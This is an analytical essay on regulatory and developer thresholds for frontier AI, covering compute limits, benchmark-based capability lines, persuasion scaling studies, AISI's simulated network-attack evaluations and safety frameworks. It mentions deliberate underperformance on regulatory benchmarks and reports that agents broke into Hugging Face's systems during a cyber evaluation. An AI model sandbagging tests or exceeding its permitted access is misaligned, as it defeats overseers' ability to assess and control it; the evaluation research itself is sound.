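We don't know whether developers keep training compute just below a legal threshold. We could test this by looking for too many models just below the threshold and too few just above it, but there aren't enough models. With about 20 models per tenfold increase in compute, a band one-tenth as wide on a log scale should contain two. It would have to contain about six before chance became an unlikely explanation, and factor-of-two errors in the compute estimates would spread any such cluster over several bands. For now, the argument that developers avoid the threshold is based on their incentives.

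Developers can also stay below a threshold by changing what counts as training, as in distillation, where they train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Recital 111 includes the compute used to generate synthetic data in the cumulative total, but the compute used to train the teacher is a separate and much larger amount.

Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generates a trillion tokens to train a student. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP without the teacher's training and 5.3 × 10^25 with it, so whether the student crosses the 10^25 threshold depends on whether the rule counts the teacher's training.

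In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines as keeping smaller variants of a general-purpose model in the general-purpose category. That would stop a developer from escaping the lower tier by shrinking its own model, but it doesn't by itself settle whether the variant also belongs in the upper tier. Erben and colleagues predict that every definition of cumulative compute will encourage designs that technically comply with it but defeat its purpose, though they don't document a case.

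Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They still recommended leaving post-training compute out of the total compared with legal thresholds, mainly because post-training usually took little compute and downstream developers often repeat it. EU and California law include it, which matters more now that developers use much more reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training made up about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute. With the same share, a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would reach 1.1 × 10^25 in total, exceeding the EU's 10^25 threshold only because post-training counts.

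Even if post-training compute counts towards the threshold, a developer could drop out of the upper tier without trying to avoid the law. If reasoning methods let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold, as Epoch AI roughly estimated, a developer could replace a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP with an equally good one at a little over 5 × 10^24. The compute a reasoning model uses to answer questions doesn't count towards the threshold.

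### How many models will be above each line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models these thresholds will capture. They projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of that compute would go to training models for release. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

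| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models per year | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

The growth above a fixed line follows from how models are spread along the compute axis. Kumar and Manning found that, for each tenfold increase in model scale, developers spent about 8 to 13 times as much compute in total. Since each larger model also takes ten times as much compute, there are roughly equal numbers of models in each tenfold step. If n is the yearly number per step and F is the compute of the largest run, the number of new models above a fixed threshold T is

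n·log₁₀(F/T)

If F grows fourfold a year, log₁₀ F rises by 0.6 a year, so the annual number of new models above a fixed threshold rises by 0.6n each year. If the threshold is instead set at F/10, the ratio of F to the threshold is always 10, so its logarithm is always 1 and the annual number stays at n.

With n = 15 and a largest run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, the formula gives about 10 new models above 10^25 FLOP that year, 20 in 2024 and 56 in 2028, for a total of roughly 200. The total above 10^26 FLOP is about 110. Both totals are higher than Kumar and Manning's medians but well inside their intervals.

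Epoch AI's median projection is that 10 models will pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. If "by 2028" also means the start of the year, this projection reaches 80 about a year before Kumar and Manning's does. Epoch's slower and faster scenarios give 61 and 528 models by 2030. The scenarios differ in investment, the yearly number of models and how many developers train near the frontier.

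Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which in April 2025 had about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26. A later count would be a useful check on the forecasts, but it would be difficult because only the developers know how much compute many frontier models used.

Neither forecast directly gives the number of regulated models. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a post-trained version of V3, but a regulator might count them separately. Kumar and Manning note that their figures include models that nobody offers in the EU or the US and leave out models that other companies have modified.

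### A line that moves with the largest run

Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They thought 10^25 captured too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A single increase would narrow the group only temporarily. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so there would soon be as many models above 10^26 as there had been above 10^25. Erben and colleagues therefore also recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year and suggested tying it to the largest known run.

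A threshold set relative to the largest training run suits the EU's stated purpose, because the European Commission describes systemic risks as coming mainly from the most advanced models "at any given point in time". Under Kumar and Manning's forecast, a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run's compute would also keep the yearly number of new models above it within the range that Erben and colleagues recommend.

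If the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest training run, a single run can change the status of other models. With Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, just below the central estimate for GPT-5. If another developer trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and GPT-5 would fall below it, even though its abilities hadn't changed. Developers also keep their compute secret, so a company might not know the threshold when it starts training. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend in compute instead of one run, which would make the threshold more predictable.

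The more basic disagreement is over whether the threshold should track a fixed level of capability or a fixed distance from the largest training run. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to between 3.6 × 10^23 and 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years to keep capturing the same capability, given the range of estimates for algorithmic progress. It would have to rise to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP to keep its distance from the largest run. Erben and colleagues argue for letting it rise because regulators can assess only a limited number of models and because society may learn to cope with abilities that were once dangerous. The second reason is plausible for some risks, such as cyber attacks that other AI systems can help to stop, but a higher threshold will exempt older models whether or not anyone has built the defences.

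### A capability line for the EU

The Act allows the Commission to use benchmarks as well as compute. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes combining several benchmark scores into one number and comparing it with a reference model's score. Outside experts wrote the proposal for the Joint Research Centre, so it is not Commission policy.

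The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. In a trial with 33 models and four benchmarks, this sum accounted for 69% of the variation in scores.

To find a model's score, a regulator would write the model's four benchmark results as fractions between 0 and 1, multiply each by its weight, add the products and subtract 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH Level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

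The four benchmarks contribute almost equally after adjustment for how widely their scores vary, so a simple average would give much the same ranking. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, which put the cutoff at 0.99, and eight models scored higher.

Published parameter and token counts make it possible to set some of these scores beside training compute, using C ≈ 6ND.

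| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Above 10^25 FLOP? | Above GPT-4o's score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 | No | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.11 | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 | Yes | No |

The two lines sort all three models differently. DeepSeek-V3 scored much higher than Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute, which is the kind of case Hooker had in mind. I picked these three models because the lines conflict on them, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the trial as a proof of concept with known faults. DeepSeek-R1 ranked near the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before it answered.

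A capability line also has borderline cases. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would have scored above it with four more correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. When Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method by adding random errors to the benchmark scores, the ranking of the 33 models changed little, but a model near the line could still cross it. With their smallest errors, typically 2.5 percentage points per benchmark, the formula gives Mistral Large about a 35% chance of crossing a fixed line at GPT-4o's score, almost the same as the 37% for a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

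The choice of reference model matters more than the weights or the errors. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the regulator and call GPT-4o an arbitrary example. By July 2025, they considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. If the threshold had been set at the score of o1-preview, an early version of o1, only one of the other 32 models would have been above it.

One proposal is to save money by testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and only models that also did well enough on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 would have to take the expensive programming tests.

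A developer might try to make its model do badly on the tests deliberately. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the same methods, its result would override the developer's. They also expect concern for reputation to discourage deliberate underperformance, since customers look at these benchmarks and a low score makes a product look weak. This deterrent is weaker if a developer reports one result to the regulator and advertises another from a more generous set-up.

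The proposal would also need regular updates as models reach the benchmarks' ceilings. Models may already have reached HumanEval's ceiling by May 2025, while the proposal was still in preparation. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, the line and the test instructions every six months. Each time the line rises, some older models could drop out of the upper tier, as with a relative compute line.

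## Persuasion and cyber attack: measuring risk against scale

Training compute and general benchmarks measure risk only indirectly. For political persuasion and cyber attack, researchers have measured the worrying ability directly. The persuasion studies plot it against model size or training compute, while the cyber studies compare models by release date, as METR does.

### One message from small and large models

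For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten US political issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Most of the 25,982 American adults who took part read one of these messages and then rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100. A control group gave a rating without reading anything. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, in percentage points.

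Twenty-two of the models had open weights and between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, and the researchers gave them all the same post-training. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Their sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. They found similar results when they assumed other sizes.

The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters (95% interval 1.5 to 4.3). Returns per added parameter therefore diminish sharply, because going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds as much as going from 70 to 700 billion. On a logarithmic axis the effect showed no sign of flattening, since adding quadratic and cubic terms did not significantly improve the fit. The preprint had "log scaling law" in its title and the published version, *Scaling language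 model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), has "diminishing returns", but both phrases describe the same logarithmic relationship.

The argument for a ceiling comes from a separate analysis of why larger models did better. The researchers gave each message up to three points, for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged two points or fewer persuaded nobody, and once the analysis adjusted for this score, model size no longer had a significant effect. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores.

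So the same data support two forecasts for a model ten times larger than these: a gain of 2.9 points if the fitted line holds, and almost no gain if the explanation is right. One comparison favours the explanation, because Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, although the line predicts a gap of 4.7 points between 7 and 300 billion parameters. But only about 350 people read messages from each of the smallest models. Hackenburg and colleagues also say the explanation is tentative, because they observed the scores and didn't assign them at random.

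The experiment used tiers as well as a curve. The researchers grouped the models into four size tiers and split readers equally among the tiers, then among the models in each tier. The tier with the smallest models had 14 and the tier with the largest had two, so each of the two largest models got around 2,400 readers. This put more data at the top of the size range, and the analysis could still use every model's actual size.

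### Conversations, compute and post-training

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested conversations instead of single messages. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK, who discussed one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. To measure the effect of scale, they used 17 models with estimated training compute from 7 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. They call this effective compute, but their figures for the open models are 6ND, with no adjustment for better algorithms.

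| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The researchers again found no flattening on the logarithmic axis, as a flexible curve did not predict left-out results significantly better than a straight line. They suggest that conversations might benefit more from scale than single messages, but the slopes provide no evidence of this. The larger open models in this study were also trained on more text, so 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute is roughly 2.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters, which is well inside the interval from the first study.

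The last row of the table shows that an outsider who knows only a frontier model's compute can't say much about how persuasive it is. Scale may still affect persuasiveness in these models, but their developers trained them in different and mostly secret ways, which can hide the effect.

Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o probably used the same pre-training compute, but the version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024. The fitted line rises by 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, so matching that gain through scale would take about 160 times as much compute, or 45 to 1,900 times given the uncertainty in the slope. The newer GPT-4o was also 1.3 points more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and 2.7 points more persuasive than Grok 3, which had an estimated 5 and 12 times its compute. The line predicts that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 would be more persuasive than the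 newer GPT-4o, by 1.2 and 1.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. Fine-tuning Llama models on successful conversations had no significant effect. They had more success with a reward model, a second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. It increased persuasion by 2.3 points on average, and it raised Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

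The University of Oxford (2025) quoted Hackenburg as saying that very small models can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones. The small model generated the replies, but the reward model that selected among them was a version of GPT-4o, a large model. The compute axis includes only the small model's compute. Someone with a laptop and no access to a large model might therefore not get the same result.

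Even so, compute tiers sort these systems badly. A threshold at 10^25 FLOP separates Llama 3.1 8B, at 7.5 × 10^23, from the older GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25, although they were about equally persuasive with the reward model. It also puts the two versions of GPT-4o in the same tier. A curve fitted to compute produces the same errors, but without a sharp cutoff.

Later work suggests that compute predicts so little partly because the models' advantage depends on how fast and how much they write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite debaters who had practised against the AI, though it didn't fit a scaling curve. The models were 4.1 points more persuasive, but that lead disappeared when they had to write at the debaters' speed and length. These limits reduced the models' persuasiveness by 4.2 points,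 more than the 3.2-point gain that the earlier study's line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. Unconstrained models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and constrained ones made about 12.

### The length of cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks cyber ability with a time horizon like METR's. It uses self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system. Human experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and AISI estimated the length of the rest. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, using at most 2.5 million tokens per task.

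AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of how long horizons take to double. AISI's November 2025 estimate was 8 months, which means 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Leaving out any single model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. AISI had put the horizon of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one. Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and passed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always passed five of them, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit.

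Six tasks are too few to establish an 80% horizon of eight hours. If they are a random sample of long cyber tasks, a model that could do only 61% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of passing all six. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite also can't show where the two models would start to fail.

AISI says it's unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Forecasters faced the same problem with the first reasoning models. The fixed token limit keeps the results comparable over time, but it may hide part of recent models' progress, because AISI found that these models gain most from a higher limit.

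### A network attack in 32 steps

A real attack usually requires many steps in a row. To test whether models can carry out such an attack, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview. AISI later tested GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports GPT-5.5's average number of steps.

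| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 |

Mythos Preview could complete a full attack, which no earlier model could do, but it got about a third further than Opus 4.6 when measured in steps. Small improvements at each step compound over a long chain, as they do in a ten-token answer. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a success rate of 0.3^(1/32), or 96.3%, per step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. A gain of about two percentage points per step, which cuts the error rate by more than half, would therefore double the number of completed attacks.

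The average number of steps gives a rough check on this model. If an attempt ends at the first failed step and each step succeeds with probability p, the expected number of completed steps is

p·(1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps then implies a p of about 95.3% and a 22% chance of finishing. It should have completed about two attacks in ten, and the chance of completing none was about 9%. For the first version of Mythos Preview, an average of 22 steps implies a p of 97.6% and between four and five completed attacks, while AISI observed three. The probability model is roughly right, but it predicts a slightly more gradual start to completions than AISI observed.

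The difference could arise because some steps are harder than others. A model that always completed 31 of the steps, and the remaining one 30% of the time, would also finish 3 attempts in 10. Improving from 30% to 60% on that step would be a large gain in one skill. Such a bottleneck occurred on Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that includes industrial equipment, where the first version of Mythos Preview kept getting stuck in the ordinary office IT. The newer checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

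Ten attempts are also too few to rule out luck. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% interval for the true completion rate runs from about 11% to 60%, and with 6 in 10 it runs from 31% to 83%. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

### When only a finished attack counts

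Counting only completed attacks exaggerates how fast skill is growing, but it may still be the right way to measure harm. A criminal who needs control of a whole network before encrypting its files gains little from a model that stops after 22 steps, so the harm from this kind of attack does have a threshold.

Where the threshold lies depends on the attacker, though. Someone who wants to steal customer records may find them halfway through the network, and a skilled person could take over from a model that gets stuck. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

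1 − (1 − q)^k

At the first Mythos Preview's 30% success rate, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. If attempts are cheap and nobody notices the failures, waiting to react until a model succeeds reliably would be far too late. A network that detects and blocks the first failed attempt removes most of the advantage of retrying.

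An even sharper change appeared in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

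A test with tasks of many difficulties shows more gradual progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) on the security company's FrontierCyber test, compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but much smaller than the jump from zero to 100% that is possible on a single network, which has only one level of difficulty. The 226 challenges are more useful for forecasting because GPT-5.6 Sol already scored well above zero on them.

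### From a test result to harm

None of these experiments measures risk directly. The harm from cyber attacks depends on how many attackers try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. The tests cover only the success rate, under artificial conditions.

The Last Ones had no defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual computers, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that there was still no security team to respond. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards as well.

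The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since a bigger budget or human help could improve their results. But their chances against a real company could be lower than the result suggests, because the missing security team and the set-up mistake both made the attack easier. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also notes, however, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

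The Jakarta Post reports that attackers have already used AI in separate attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Cases like these show that the risk is real, but nobody can plot them on a chart of harm against capability without knowing what the attackers could have done unaided.

The gap between capability and harm is easier to quantify for persuasion. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If one voter in ten had a single conversation like this, the average attitude across the electorate would have moved by 0.19 points months later, enough to matter only in a very close vote. If a model with ten times the compute added 1.6 points at first and the same share of the effect lasted, the average would move by only another 0.02 points,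 whereas doubling the number of people who have the conversation would add 0.19.

Reach is therefore likely to matter more than scale, and it is also the least certain part of the calculation. The participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that long political conversations with an AI would be easy to reproduce elsewhere. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and it isn't known whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

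Reach matters for cyber attacks too, because few attackers can use a frontier model with its safeguards off. Open-weight models are easier to misuse because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the best open models could handle tasks between a quarter and two fifths as long as the best closed models could. AISI found a smaller gap in later tests, but warned that those tests don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

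## Capability levels in developers' safety policies

Developers have to decide whether to release a new model long before anyone can reliably estimate how much harm it will do. They have only test scores, expert opinions and perhaps a trend. Most leading developers have therefore written policies that use this evidence to assign models to capability levels, each with extra safeguards. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the principle an if-then commitment, meaning that the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability.

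### The levels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI defines its two levels in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* and explains what each requires in *Preparedness Framework v2*. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains Google DeepMind's levels.

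| Level | What the model could do without safeguards | What the developer plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Reduce the risk sufficiently before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Open up new routes to severe harm | Reduce the risk during development too |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons | Block dangerous requests and protect the model from theft |
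| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace world-leading specialists in creating new weapons | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses |
| Google, tracked capability level | Contribute to significant harm | Apply proportionate safeguards |
| Google, critical capability level | Contribute to severe harm | Also make a formal case that the model is safe to release |

The same name can mean different capability levels at different companies. A model reaches Google's critical level for cyber attacks if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. That is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level.

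Anthropic used to sort whole models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In October 2024, it redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards, so that a single dangerous ability could trigger protections suited to it. Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for its protections against CB-1 risks.

### From an acceptable risk to a capability level

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies base their capability levels on risk. A company would first state how much risk it accepts, then map the ways a model could lead to harm, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk over that limit.

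Suppose a company accepts an extra chance of 1 in 1,000 a year that someone carries out a certain attack. If 20 groups a year would try it with the model's help, the model must not raise each group's chance of success by more than 0.005 percentage points. If safeguards stop 90% of the groups from getting any help, the limit for the rest is ten times higher. The right capability level therefore depends on the safeguards and on the number of groups. If that number could be from 5 to 80, the limit without safeguards could be from 0.02 down to about 0.001 percentage points.

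No test can measure such small changes in success, which helps explain why developers define their levels with phrases like "significantly help". Koessler and colleagues objected in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was. Google now considers likelihood, including how often people have tried to misuse similar models, but only when judging whether its safeguards are sufficient.

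### How far a model can move between tests

From October 2024, Anthropic required a comprehensive new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Its original policy of 2023 had allowed only three months. If effective compute grows by a factor of g a year, the number of months it takes to rise by a factor of r is

12 · ln r / ln g

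If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms contribute another factor of three, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and quadruples every 6.1 months.

The 2023 policy also had a sixfold buffer, a safety margin between the current model and the dangerous level. If the buffer refers to effective compute, a model just outside the buffer would take 7.9 months to reach the dangerous level, so a test after 6.1 months would come in time.

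The margin may fail if capability rises faster than expected. On a hypothetical test of a dangerous ability, models gain 20 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, so the sixfold buffer equals about 16 points. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, models gain about 2 points a month. The table shows what happens at faster rates if developers test every six months and the model enters the buffer at a random time between two tests.

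| Points gained per month | Months to cross the buffer | Chance of passing the level before a test | Longest time above the level unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0% | none |
| 3 | 5.3 | 11% | 0.7 months |
| 4 | 4 | 33% | 2 months |
| 8 | 2 | 67% | 4 months |

Without a buffer, the model would always pass the level before a test showed it had, by three months on average.

If scores rise faster because compute is growing faster, a schedule based on effective compute brings the next test sooner, but it doesn't help if each increase in compute starts to add more capability. At 40 points per tenfold increase in compute, a fourfold increase adds 24 points, which is more than the buffer. A jump like Claude Mythos Preview's on AISI's cyber tasks could also exceed a margin based on the earlier trend.

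The margin has to allow for errors in the tests as well. If the score rises by s points a month, tests are T months apart and their typical error is σ, a reasonable margin is

s·T + 1.64·σ

With normally distributed errors, a test will underestimate the model by more than 1.64·σ only 5% of the time.

Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because frequent testing left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and develop better methods. Suppose quick tests every three months have a typical error of 8 points and thorough tests every six months have one of 4. If scores rise by 2 points a month, both schedules need a margin of about 19 points. If they rise by 4 points a month, the three-month schedule needs 25 points and the six-month schedule 31, so with faster progress, frequent testing needs a smaller margin even though each test is less accurate.

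Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to justify a precise buffer. Its current policy has no compute trigger either. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed. At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute rises 3.9-fold in six months, almost the same as the old trigger. At 50-fold growth, it would rise sevenfold. The separate analyses should cover large jumps if Anthropic recognises them.

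Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn it when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or adjust the alerts. It may also adjust an alert that a model has set off if the model still seems far from the critical level. That is sensible after a false alarm, but a company that raised the alert every time would eventually have no margin left between the alert and the critical level. Google gives no figure for this margin, so outsiders can't check whether it is wide enough.

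### How OpenAI classified Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. It was the first model to which OpenAI had applied that level for cyber risk. Such a precaution can be reasonable even if the model is probably below the level. Let p be the probability that the model is above it, and suppose that missing a dangerous model is k times as bad as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one. Extra safeguards are then worthwhile if

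p > 1 / (1 + k)

If k is 4, the developer should act at a probability of 20%, and if k is 19, at 5%.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI was still testing the model, but it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold and estimated that the expanded monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitored.

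OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without step-by-step human guidance:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

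In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did much better on that test than GPT-5.6 Sol.

No single one of these results is enough to determine whether Astra met the definition. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could do, and two systems are not obviously "many". OpenAI had to use judgement, and another company could reasonably have decided a few weeks earlier or later.

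A level set in advance is useful because it commits the company to act when acting is expensive. OpenAI had already promised to put safeguards in place during the development of any Critical model, so the August finding had consequences before Astra was ready for release. However, the level wasn't the only reason for the slowdown. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July.

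### Why Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion in another borderline case. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

To cross Anthropic's current CB-2 threshold, a model must let a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The team must be able to design and use a new chemical or biological weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19. Anthropic uses "well-resourced team" to mean something like a group with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. A model could halve such a team's work without crossing the threshold if the team still needed the specialist.

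On 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published the verdict on Mythos 5, Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording may well be better, but anyone comparing the verdict with those on earlier models has to check whether any difference comes from the model or from the definition.

Crossing CB-2 would have obliged Anthropic to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider set of uses. The company also recommends much stronger security at this level, enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing the model, but only as an industry-wide standard that it does not promise to meet alone.

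### Differences within a level

A label doesn't show how close a model is to the next level. OpenAI treated both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, but the first only as a precaution. Similarly, "has not crossed CB-2" applies both to a model that saves an expert team one day of work and to one that does nearly everything a missing specialist would do. Developers could keep the levels and solve much of this problem by also publishing an estimate of how far each model is from the next level, with a margin of error.

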